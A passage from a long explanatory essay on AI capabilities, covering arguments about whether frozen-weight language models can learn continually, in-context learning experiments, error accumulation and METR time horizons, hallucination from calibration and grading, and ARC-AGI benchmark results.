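3. To keep imitating the network correctly, the transformer would have to keep improving, and eventually find strategies that appear nowhere in the recording.
4. The network improves because every step changes its weights and later changes build on earlier ones. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its *activations*, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing its input.
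5. The only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out. A system that does this is running the learning algorithm, not imitating it.

Byrnes grants that an ideal predictor would succeed. The one inside AIXI searches over every computable process, so it would eventually find the deep Q network's own learning rule. Training a transformer can only find the best imitation that a transformer can compute, and he thinks the real learning rule is far beyond what a transformer can compute. More recordings would bring the transformer closer to that best imitation, which might still be poor.

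Byrnes does expect models with fixed weights to manage small amounts of learning, because researchers have shown that a transformer's activations can reproduce a few steps of weight updates. In his example, a model could imitate a typical person, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory. But it could not imitate the studying itself well enough to learn a field that is missing from its training data. Byrnes says it doesn't follow that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence, and he expects someone to invent a method for continual learning sooner or later. In the discussion he extends his claim to reinforcement learning, which he argues can't teach a frozen model to learn this way either.

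Algorithm Distillation looks like a counterexample, since its frozen model improved with practice on narrow tasks. Byrnes distrusts this line of research because it rarely separates learning how to learn from learning what the teacher learned. Suppose someone watches a friend take 20 tries to find the weak point of an enemy in a video game, then beats the same enemy in two. The watcher has learned about the enemy without getting better at learning. The model in Algorithm Distillation had learned more than what its teacher found, since the hidden goals were in new places, but every task of a given type called for the same kind of search.

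As a cleaner test, Byrnes proposes ending the recordings well before the teacher stops improving and seeing whether the imitator keeps improving beyond the best play it ever saw. He knows of no paper in which it does. One person in the discussion reported a very small success. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate 50 steps of a standard method for choosing between levers with unknown payouts, and it kept learning up to step 100. But that method only has to remember a count and an average for each lever, while a deep Q network has to learn what the images on the screen mean.

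### The linear algebra thought experiment

Byrnes has a second thought experiment that is closer to how people use language models. Suppose a company removes all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a set of training text and trains a model from scratch on what remains. It then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's input. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the textbooks don't answer, or develop the subject further.

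His reason is that the subject is a web of concepts that depend on one another. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a vector that keeps or reverses its direction when the matrix multiplies it. Nobody can use that definition without knowing what a matrix is and how to multiply by one. A human student works on matrices for a few weeks until they are familiar, and this changes the student's brain before the chapter on eigenvectors, whereas the model's weights stay the same from chapter to chapter.

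A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs 30 to understand matrices from the textbook, 30 more for multiplication, and 30 more for eigenvectors. That leaves ten for the question, which isn't enough if the question also depends on a fourth new concept. A longer textbook doesn't help, because the model processes all its pages in parallel, and what a high layer computes on page 12 can't reach a low layer on page 72.

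A model can take many passes to reach an answer by writing out its reasoning, with each new token fed back in at the bottom layer. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain of calculations can be up to a million steps long. However, only the chosen token travels from the top of the network back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is at most about 16 bits per token, or 20 kilobytes for the whole chain.

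Byrnes thinks the model's notes don't help, because they are just more text for it to understand. If it writes that a matrix is a way of transforming vectors, it has added a sentence that the textbook probably already contained. On the next pass, it has to make sense of the textbook and the notes together, from the beginning, with the same 100 layers. He believes no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never been trained on linear algebra.

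His most persistent critic in the discussion disagreed about what happens when the model rereads a note. A transformer stores some of its activations for every token it has processed and can use them when processing later tokens. If the model writes a very good explanation of matrices, the activations stored at its end might hold a compact representation of the idea. The model could then use that representation from an early layer onwards, much as it uses knowledge in its weights. Ordinary documents often introduce new terms and then use them, so pretraining should reward this to some extent. RL could reinforce it by teaching the model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try a different explanation when one isn't working.

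The parity experiments described earlier show that notes can sometimes do what this critic hopes. The transformers wrote down each running product as a single number, which the next pass could use immediately. The disagreement is about whether notes on eigenvectors can work the same way. A model needs no new concept to use "−1", but when it reads a summary of matrix multiplication, it may have to work out most of the idea again.

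Byrnes thinks everyday experience supports his theory. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would make less sense if models could pick up new concepts easily from their input. Users report that models do worst in unusual private codebases, and that on very original work they fall back on familiar ideas. These observations fit his theory, but we would also expect them if models simply made more mistakes on long and complicated inputs.

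The two did not reach agreement. The critic conceded that current models are bad at this, that pretraining might not build the necessary machinery, and that RL is an inefficient way to build it. He had become slightly less confident that a good enough explanation could exist for a near-future model, but still found it plausible. He also doubted that it mattered much for automating AI research, where people have already worked out most of the concepts and plenty of useful work needs few new ones. Another participant sided with Byrnes, arguing that compressing years of human concept-building into about ten serial steps would probably fail in practice. A third thought the limit was real but disagreed about its cause, because a network that updated a large enough memory at every step could get around it even if trained only by imitation. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle but did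 not believe training would ever produce such a network.

### Giving models something new to learn

Nobody appears to have run the linear algebra experiment, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a similar one in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, which predates digital computers and programming languages. They tested whether this model and smaller ones like it could write Python. They gave each model a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test.

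The models solved some of the problems, but far fewer than models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct solution was either a simple one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the input contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The 13-billion-parameter model wrote the decoding function by copying that function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests it had some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, though people knew about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931. Performance rose slowly but steadily with scale.

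This is weak support for Byrnes. A few example functions help much less than a shelf of textbooks would, and the models had no RL training in reasoning, so the experiment did not test the replies about written notes. Levine and colleagues also had to work with badly scanned books, and found that models learn from raw machine transcriptions only 30% as efficiently as from human ones, and 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. Some later text also got into the training data, since the model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany, but a few documents of that kind seem unlikely to have taught it Python.

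Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) went further in *Learning to Learn a Language* and removed all human language from training. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes generated by small random programs. Each program had a few dozen internal values that influenced one another, and it produced one byte at each step. Some values changed at every step and others only every few steps, so the output contained both short-range and long-range patterns, as real text does. Every training sequence came from a different program, so the model could not memorise the programs and could reduce its loss only by getting better at inferring an unfamiliar program from its output so far.

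With its weights frozen, the model then read Wikipedia in six languages. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, the level of random guessing, and after a million bytes (about 200,000 words of English) had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. On Gwern's rough scale, even 2.4 bits for English would mean the model had learned to spell and was close to the point where sentences begin to make sense. The model also predicted computer code better than PPMd, a strong general-purpose compression program (1.54 bits per byte against 1.82), and learned from examples to count and compare numbers.

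So a network with fixed weights can learn a lot about something entirely new. This network's architecture partly avoids Byrnes's objection, because three quarters of its layers carry a memory forward from one byte to the next. But it still predicted Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models do, and predicting the next letter of an article falls far short of understanding it.

The model never did better than chance at predicting the binary digits of π, even after a million of them. A short program can calculate these digits, so the predictor inside AIXI would eventually find that program and make almost no further mistakes. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich had trained their model to recognise a wide range of patterns, but the digits themselves showed no sign of this one. This is a simple case of what Byrnes describes, in which the right hypothesis is not among those available to the network.

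### Learning from documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to ordinary work than learning a language from nothing, which most jobs don't require. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents containing information that models could not have seen in training, or had probably seen very little of. One set describes the legal system of an invented country, including its past cases, and the model has to decide new ones. Others contain a manual for a new product, the rules of a made-up programming language, or experimental data from which the model has to infer a law. The documents average about 10,000 tokens, so they fit easily into the model's input.

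Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks in early 2026. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A model answering without the documents solved less than 1%, so nearly all of this success came from learning during the test.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, a summary of the benchmark, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all its criteria, and each task has 16.6 on average. If a model met each criterion independently with probability p, it would solve about p^16.6 of the tasks, so a score of 23.7% corresponds to a p of about 92%. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, which would make the true figure lower, but a model could meet most of the criteria in each task and still score badly.

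Dou and colleagues found that many of the mistakes came from ignoring what the documents said. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the specific requirements in these tasks to something in the task or its documents, and 72% to an explicit statement. Yet twelve existing methods for helping models with such tasks did little better than putting all the documents in the input. Models also scored low on *CLBench-V*, a separate test from July 2026 whose material includes images. The best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

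Byrnes's theory doesn't predict that a model will overlook a clearly stated rule. A model that does so has not run out of layers, and better training may well fix the problem. His theory best fits the results on tasks that require finding a pattern in data or working within a simulation, where the average fell to 11.8%. But those tasks also had the longest documents, about 17,000 tokens on average, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from having to form new ideas.

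### Changing the weights after all

If a model with fixed weights can't learn enough from its input, the alternative is to update the weights. The simplest way is to keep training the model on the data it processes in use. But this can damage what it already knows, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. A model trained for a month on one firm's tax records might get worse at writing letters. Mixing old material into the new training data reduces the damage, but every update then takes more computation. The brain may also mix old material with new when it replays important memories.

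Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes updates cheaper by leaving the original weights alone. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by large grids of weights. For a grid W, LoRA trains two much thinner grids, B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A company can store one such adapter for each customer or subject and remove it without affecting the rest of the model.

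Training an adapter still takes many steps. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to read a document and produce the adapter immediately. The model can then use the document's contents without having the document in its input. Byrnes did not think this met his definition of continual learning. His objection about layers also seems to apply to the second network, which has to extract everything it can from a document in a single pass.

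Repeating the process might solve this problem. If the model updated its adapter after the chapter on matrices, then read the chapter on eigenvectors with the updated version, the second chapter could build on the first, as it does for a human student. One reply to Byrnes suggested applying learned updates repeatedly in roughly this way. Another conceded that current adapters are too small to hold a whole new field, but said there was no reason they couldn't be as large as the model itself.

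There is also some evidence that a network can learn how to learn without forgetting. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie and colleagues trained networks to develop their own learning methods, using an objective that counted performance on old tasks as well as new ones. The resulting methods beat human-designed ones on a standard test in which a system learns to recognise handwritten digits a few at a time and can't go back to earlier ones. This is a small counterexample to Byrnes's view that nobody can train a system to learn continually, though recognising ten digits is far short of the years of accumulated learning he has in mind.

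Byrnes counts a model that trains on its own best reasoning as a genuine continual learner, since its weights change, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts this way. When someone pointed to a recent system that seemed to make progress in mathematics by a similar method, he replied that it relied on a program to check its proofs, while human mathematicians managed for centuries without one. He then chose to wait and see. Another participant still believed, as he had long argued, that learning from the input alone would never be enough. But he said this view had made his predictions about AI worse, and he now leaned towards betting that a slightly cleverer form of occasional fine-tuning would be enough.

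### How much of this does a job need?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the lack of continual learning is a large part of why AI had brought so little economic value outside programming by the end of 2025. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he dismisses the common explanation that businesses are slow to adopt new technology as "cope for missing capabilities". He borrows Byrnes's argument that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy almost immediately, so an AI that could do what they do would not have to wait for businesses to reorganise around it. Patel still expects true AGI within a decade or two.

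The comparison with immigrants is a good argument that slow adoption doesn't explain everything. It is less convincing as an argument that adoption doesn't matter, because employers already know how to hire and supervise people and whom to hold responsible for mistakes. Even if Patel is right that AI lacks an important ability, that ability might be reliability rather than learning.

Those who think current methods will be enough usually propose combining notes with retraining. Developers could extend the RL they already do by having a model complete one task, write notes, and use them on a second task, then rewarding it based on both results. The model would then learn to write useful notes. A firm could keep its notes private and load them into the next version of the model, which matters because many businesses won't let a developer train on their confidential data.

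Where customers allow it, developers could train each new model on what its predecessors learned at work. One participant in the discussion estimated that an input of 10 million tokens would hold everything a teacher says in about a year. A model could learn from its input for a few months, until the next training run put the most useful lessons into the weights.

Byrnes responds to the idea of a large store of notes by imagining a prehistoric man who is given a database of a thousand textbooks and asked to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up the safety limits for pulsed lasers, but he wouldn't know what a laser was. Looking things up may also be worse than reading them in full. A user in the same discussion said that Claude had learned long documents about as well as a person when it read them from start to finish, but that when it began searching them for relevant passages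 instead, it behaved like someone who owned the book but had never read it.

Most workers, however, are not in the prehistoric man's position. A new bookkeeper has already learned accounting when she starts, and so has a language model. She could write down nearly everything she learns on the job, about the firm and her own mistakes, in sentences that a language model could interpret. So even if Byrnes is right that no frozen model will ever found a new science, a frozen model with good notes might still be able to keep a firm's books.

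CL-bench is more worrying evidence for this kind of job because it tests whether models act on what they have just read. If GPT-5.1's errors were independent, its score would imply that it misses one written instruction in twelve. A model that misses instructions that often needs someone to check its work, however good the notes are.

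## Whether larger models become reliable

A model that misses one written instruction in twelve would follow a list of fifty without a slip only about 1% of the time. Yann LeCun built a general argument against language models on this kind of calculation, in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (*Autoregressive* means that the model produces each token from the ones before it.) If each step has the same chance e of going wrong, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is:

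P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model with a 1% error rate per step completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. With a 0.1% error rate, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. LeCun hopes to avoid this accumulation of errors with his design, which plans by predicting abstract summaries.

The calculation assumes that the model never corrects itself. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, an error rate of 1% effectively falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Models have become better at this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

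Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same formula also gives grounds for optimism. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of success falls to s after this many steps:

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 50%, that is 69 steps when the model gets 99% of steps right and 693 when it gets 99.9% right. A test of short questions would barely distinguish these two models, yet the second can complete tasks ten times as long. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the length of the tasks a model can complete keeps doubling.

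### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 42 and "river" is −17, and they are named in that order, the right answers are 42 and then 25.

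In one test, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, even though most of the smaller ones could already do a single step well.

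The models also got worse as the conversation went on. Errors carried over from earlier turns don't fully explain this, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to a wrong total. To find the cause, they changed the earlier answers in the conversation. When they made every earlier answer correct, the models still did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, presumably because the input was longer. This problem shrank with scale, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further the more errors they inserted. Even the largest models still had this problem.

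Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and it follows naturally from next-token prediction. A transcript full of wrong sums will probably continue with another wrong sum, so a perfect predictor would assign a high probability to one. Lower excess loss is therefore no reason to expect the problem to go away.

Reasoning did fix the problem, at least on this task. Versions of Qwen3 trained with RL to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling ordinary models to check their work was not enough. RL may have helped by rewarding correct answers instead of likely continuations. But the reasoning models also worked out each answer without referring to their earlier ones, and hiding the earlier turns from ordinary models reduced the problem too, so it is unclear how much RL itself contributed.

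Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured the largest number of words whose values a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not add up four when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, could add up over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

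A simple program could do these sums perfectly, and real jobs involve decisions that nobody can write out in advance as a list of words. Still, the experiment separates the effects of size and reasoning, which usually come together. Size made each step more dependable, but reasoning increased the number of steps models could complete by much more, and only reasoning stopped old errors from causing new ones.

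### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on longer and more realistic tasks. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating their success rate to the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than the person did.

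Users often need a success rate well above 50%, and METR also reports an 80% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to relate the two. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, so that its success rate falls like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope. With h for the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

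P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 80% horizon should then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For the models in METR's original study the 80% horizon was shorter than this, about a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was further off still. METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. No constant failure rate fits both figures:

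| | Success on 27-minute tasks | Success on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimates | 80% | 50% |
| Constant rate that matches the 50% horizon | 94% | 50% |
| Constant rate that matches the 80% horizon | 80% | 9% |

Opus 4.5 failed on the shorter tasks about three times as often as one would expect from its record on the longer ones, assuming that failures simply accumulate as a task gets longer.

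However, these figures are uncertain. METR (2026) has said that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were worse for Opus 4.5. If the 50% horizon were 1 hour 49 minutes, the low end of METR's range, the ratio would be 0.25, which is much more ordinary. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a small change in the success rate on those tasks could move an 80% horizon of 27 minutes a long way.

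Reliability on METR's tasks has continued to improve quickly, by the 80% standard as well as the 50% one. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. That is about nine times the first estimate of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, though METR changed its tasks and corrected a calculation error between the two estimates.

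Larger predictors probably explain only part of this improvement. If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling its horizon requires halving that rate. Halving a predictor's excess loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute, and no developer has increased its pretraining compute by that much every few months. So either the failure rate falls much faster than excess loss, or most of the improvement came from RL, longer reasoning and better tools.

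The horizons are of very little use for judging work that requires 99% reliability. A constant failure rate would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. Two other standard curves, which pass through both of its measured horizons, give 7 seconds and 2.5 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the 99% horizon will lag the 50% horizon by about two years on the constant-rate curve and about four years on the other two.

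### Does the same task fail every time?

A constant failure rate could be the wrong model for two reasons. An agent might become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then. Or tasks of the same length might differ in difficulty.

Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 30 hours on the rest. It completes about 74% of 30-minute tasks and 45% of five-hour tasks, with nearly all of the five-hour successes coming from the easier half. If the agent had the same constant failure rate on every task, completing 74% of 30-minute tasks would imply completing only 5% of five-hour tasks. Its failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it stays constant throughout each task.

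Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In February 2026 he nevertheless concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that failure rates do fall during a task. He relied on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the time scale. A value of k below 1 means the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better on very long tasks. Ord sees this as an important gap between people and AI, but the human figure mixes people of different ability, which would also make k look lower.

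In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve with k below 1 cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task, but that repeated attempts at the same tasks might. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to complete two hours of work twice as to complete four hours of equally difficult work once. If the rate falls over time, the agent is more likely to complete the four hours once. Zhao therefore compared how often two attempts at a task both succeeded with how often one attempt succeeded on tasks twice as long.

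The main analyses did not clearly show a falling failure rate for any model, and they pointed to a rising one for the five strongest models in METR's older data. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would tasks whose difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need to complete them. In METR's newer data, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with times from actual human attempts. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody can check from these data. So we shouldn't infer from METR's curves that agents recover as they go along, but we can't yet conclude that they get worse.

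The evidence is clearer that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. LeCun's calculation best describes the tasks with mixed results. Trying again would not have helped on the tasks GPT-5 always failed.

An average success rate hides this difference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures consistency separately. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is:

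(2p − 1)²

An agent that completes each task 60% of the time scores 0.04 for consistency. One that always completes the same six tasks in ten and always fails the other four scores 1, although both have an average success rate of 60%. The second agent is much more useful to an employer who can learn which tasks to give it. But consistency can't be the only goal, since an agent that always fails also scores 1.

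The paper measures separately how well an agent copes with faults and how well its confidence predicts its success. For faults, it divides the agent's success rate when tools fail by its normal success rate, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. For confidence, it measures how often the agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. An agent that is always more confident about the tasks it completes can warn its user before it makes a mistake, even if it makes many. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the severity of failures matters too, because most are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An agent that deletes a customer database once a year could still score very well on all of these measures.

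### Facts that appear only once

Some consistent failures happen because the training text doesn't contain enough information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. False citations can be costly, as when a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that cited cases a model had made up.

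In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated predictor will make up some kinds of facts at a predictable rate, even under ideal conditions. Birthdays are one such kind, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 true statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we put the statements in random order, the last one has a 20% chance of giving a birthday that has not already appeared. So we should expect about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source to give birthdays missing from the training text.

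A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that weren't in its training text. But in those cases it has no information about which of 365 dates is right, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements. About a fifth of the birthdays it writes will be false, even though that text contained no errors.

A perfect predictor would not do this, because it would have the true dates. These errors are part of the excess loss from training on limited text, and adding parameters can't supply the missing information. More text helps if it repeats the birthdays, but it also mentions new people whose birthdays appear only once. This is consistent with larger models making fewer mistakes about well-known facts, as GPT-4.5 did, while still giving made-up answers about obscure ones.

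A model could avoid the falsehood by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because of the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 10% sure of a date gets 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know, so training that raises such scores also encourages guessing.

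"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and subtracting points for mistakes. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the required confidence. If t is 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then loses 8 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when that chance is above 90%. RL with this kind of score could make a model more honest about what it doesn't know, without making it larger. The model would still have to look up facts it hasn't learned, such as people's birthdays.

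### Reliability at work

METR's tasks have clearer instructions than most jobs and can be checked automatically. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic check. Results also vary widely by type of work. For tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

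OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their own staff use agents. By Naam's calculation, the agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Staff may also give agents harder work as they improve, which would keep the success rate down. Even so, a gap this large suggests that performance on METR's tasks greatly overstates how long an agent can work reliably inside a real project.

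METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

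RL is harder to use for this kind of work because developers can't quickly and automatically reward a good choice of research question. Longer reasoning can't make up for this if the model hasn't learned what a useful evaluation looks like. Scale might still help, since training text contains many examples of good judgment, but the results so far give little reason to expect larger models to do such work reliably without people checking it.

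## Whether the gains on unfamiliar problems came from scale or from method

Many AI tests resemble things that people have written about at length, so a model may do well on them by recalling similar examples. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, on which memory would help as little as possible. It consists of puzzles made of coloured squares. Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, the organisation that runs this test and its two successors.

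Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first pair has three grey bars, and the tallest turns red. In the next pair, five bars lie on their sides, and the longest turns red. Given a new grid with four bars, the solver must turn the longest one red and leave everything else unchanged. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge, and people find them easy. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

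Scores on these tests are the closest thing to a public experiment on scale, because the puzzles in each test stayed the same while companies changed different things about their models at different times.

### From GPT-3 to o3

GPT-3 solved none of ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). GPT-4, released between the two, used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-3. Larger predictors learned a great deal but hardly improved at these puzzles. This is some of the best evidence that scale alone is not enough, although the models had to answer without first reasoning at length.

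Then, in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute (ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*). At least three things had changed since GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained the model with RL to reason at length, the model used far more compute on each puzzle, and its training data included the test's public practice puzzles.

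Inference-time compute probably doesn't explain the jump by itself. When o3 used 172 times as much, it failed about half as often, but its score rose by only 12 percentage points. With the smaller amount, it already scored 71 points higher than GPT-4o. Even then it reasoned for much longer than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o had never learned to make good use of so much reasoning.

The practice puzzles are harder to rule out as an explanation for the gain. ARC Prize publishes them for people to train on, so OpenAI broke no rule by using them, and they did not include the scored puzzles. But a model that has practised on many of these puzzles is no longer facing an unfamiliar kind of problem. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, so outsiders could not investigate the one that set the record.

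### ARC-AGI-2 and OpenAI's loss figures

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids with more complicated rules, often several at once. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, but up to ten tried it, so this doesn't show that an average person could solve them all.

The released o3 scored about 3% in May 2025. Companies then reported scores of 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and 85.0% for GPT-5.5 in April, according to figures collected by the website There's An AI For That. In July, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026)).

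These scores don't show whether the underlying predictors had improved, but OpenAI later published figures that help. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the prediction loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of the same figures, estimates that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026.

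Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If he is right, OpenAI's best score rose by more than 80 points on ARC-AGI-1 and about 50 on ARC-AGI-2 while its next-token predictors hardly improved. This is the strongest evidence in the ARC record that the gains came from method.

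However, the flat stretch could partly be an illusion. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new system needs 10% fewer tokens for the same code, each token covers more code, and a loss of 0.91 per new token is equivalent to about 0.82 per old one, so a substantial improvement would look like no change. Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out code to test on.

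Even if the loss was flat, prediction may have mattered a lot. OpenAI says that GPT-4 was good enough to use written reasoning productively, and that this led to the reasoning models. RL can reinforce only the attempts a model already makes, so RL on reasoning may have worked because of the earlier scaling.

Companies may also have used RL on tasks that resemble the tests. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on other measures but not on WeirdML, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their RL on this kind of task. If that is the reason, RL mostly improves the kinds of work that developers aim it at, and high scores on grid puzzles may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles.

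### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid and some available actions but gets no instructions, so has to discover what the actions do and how to win. In one game, tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

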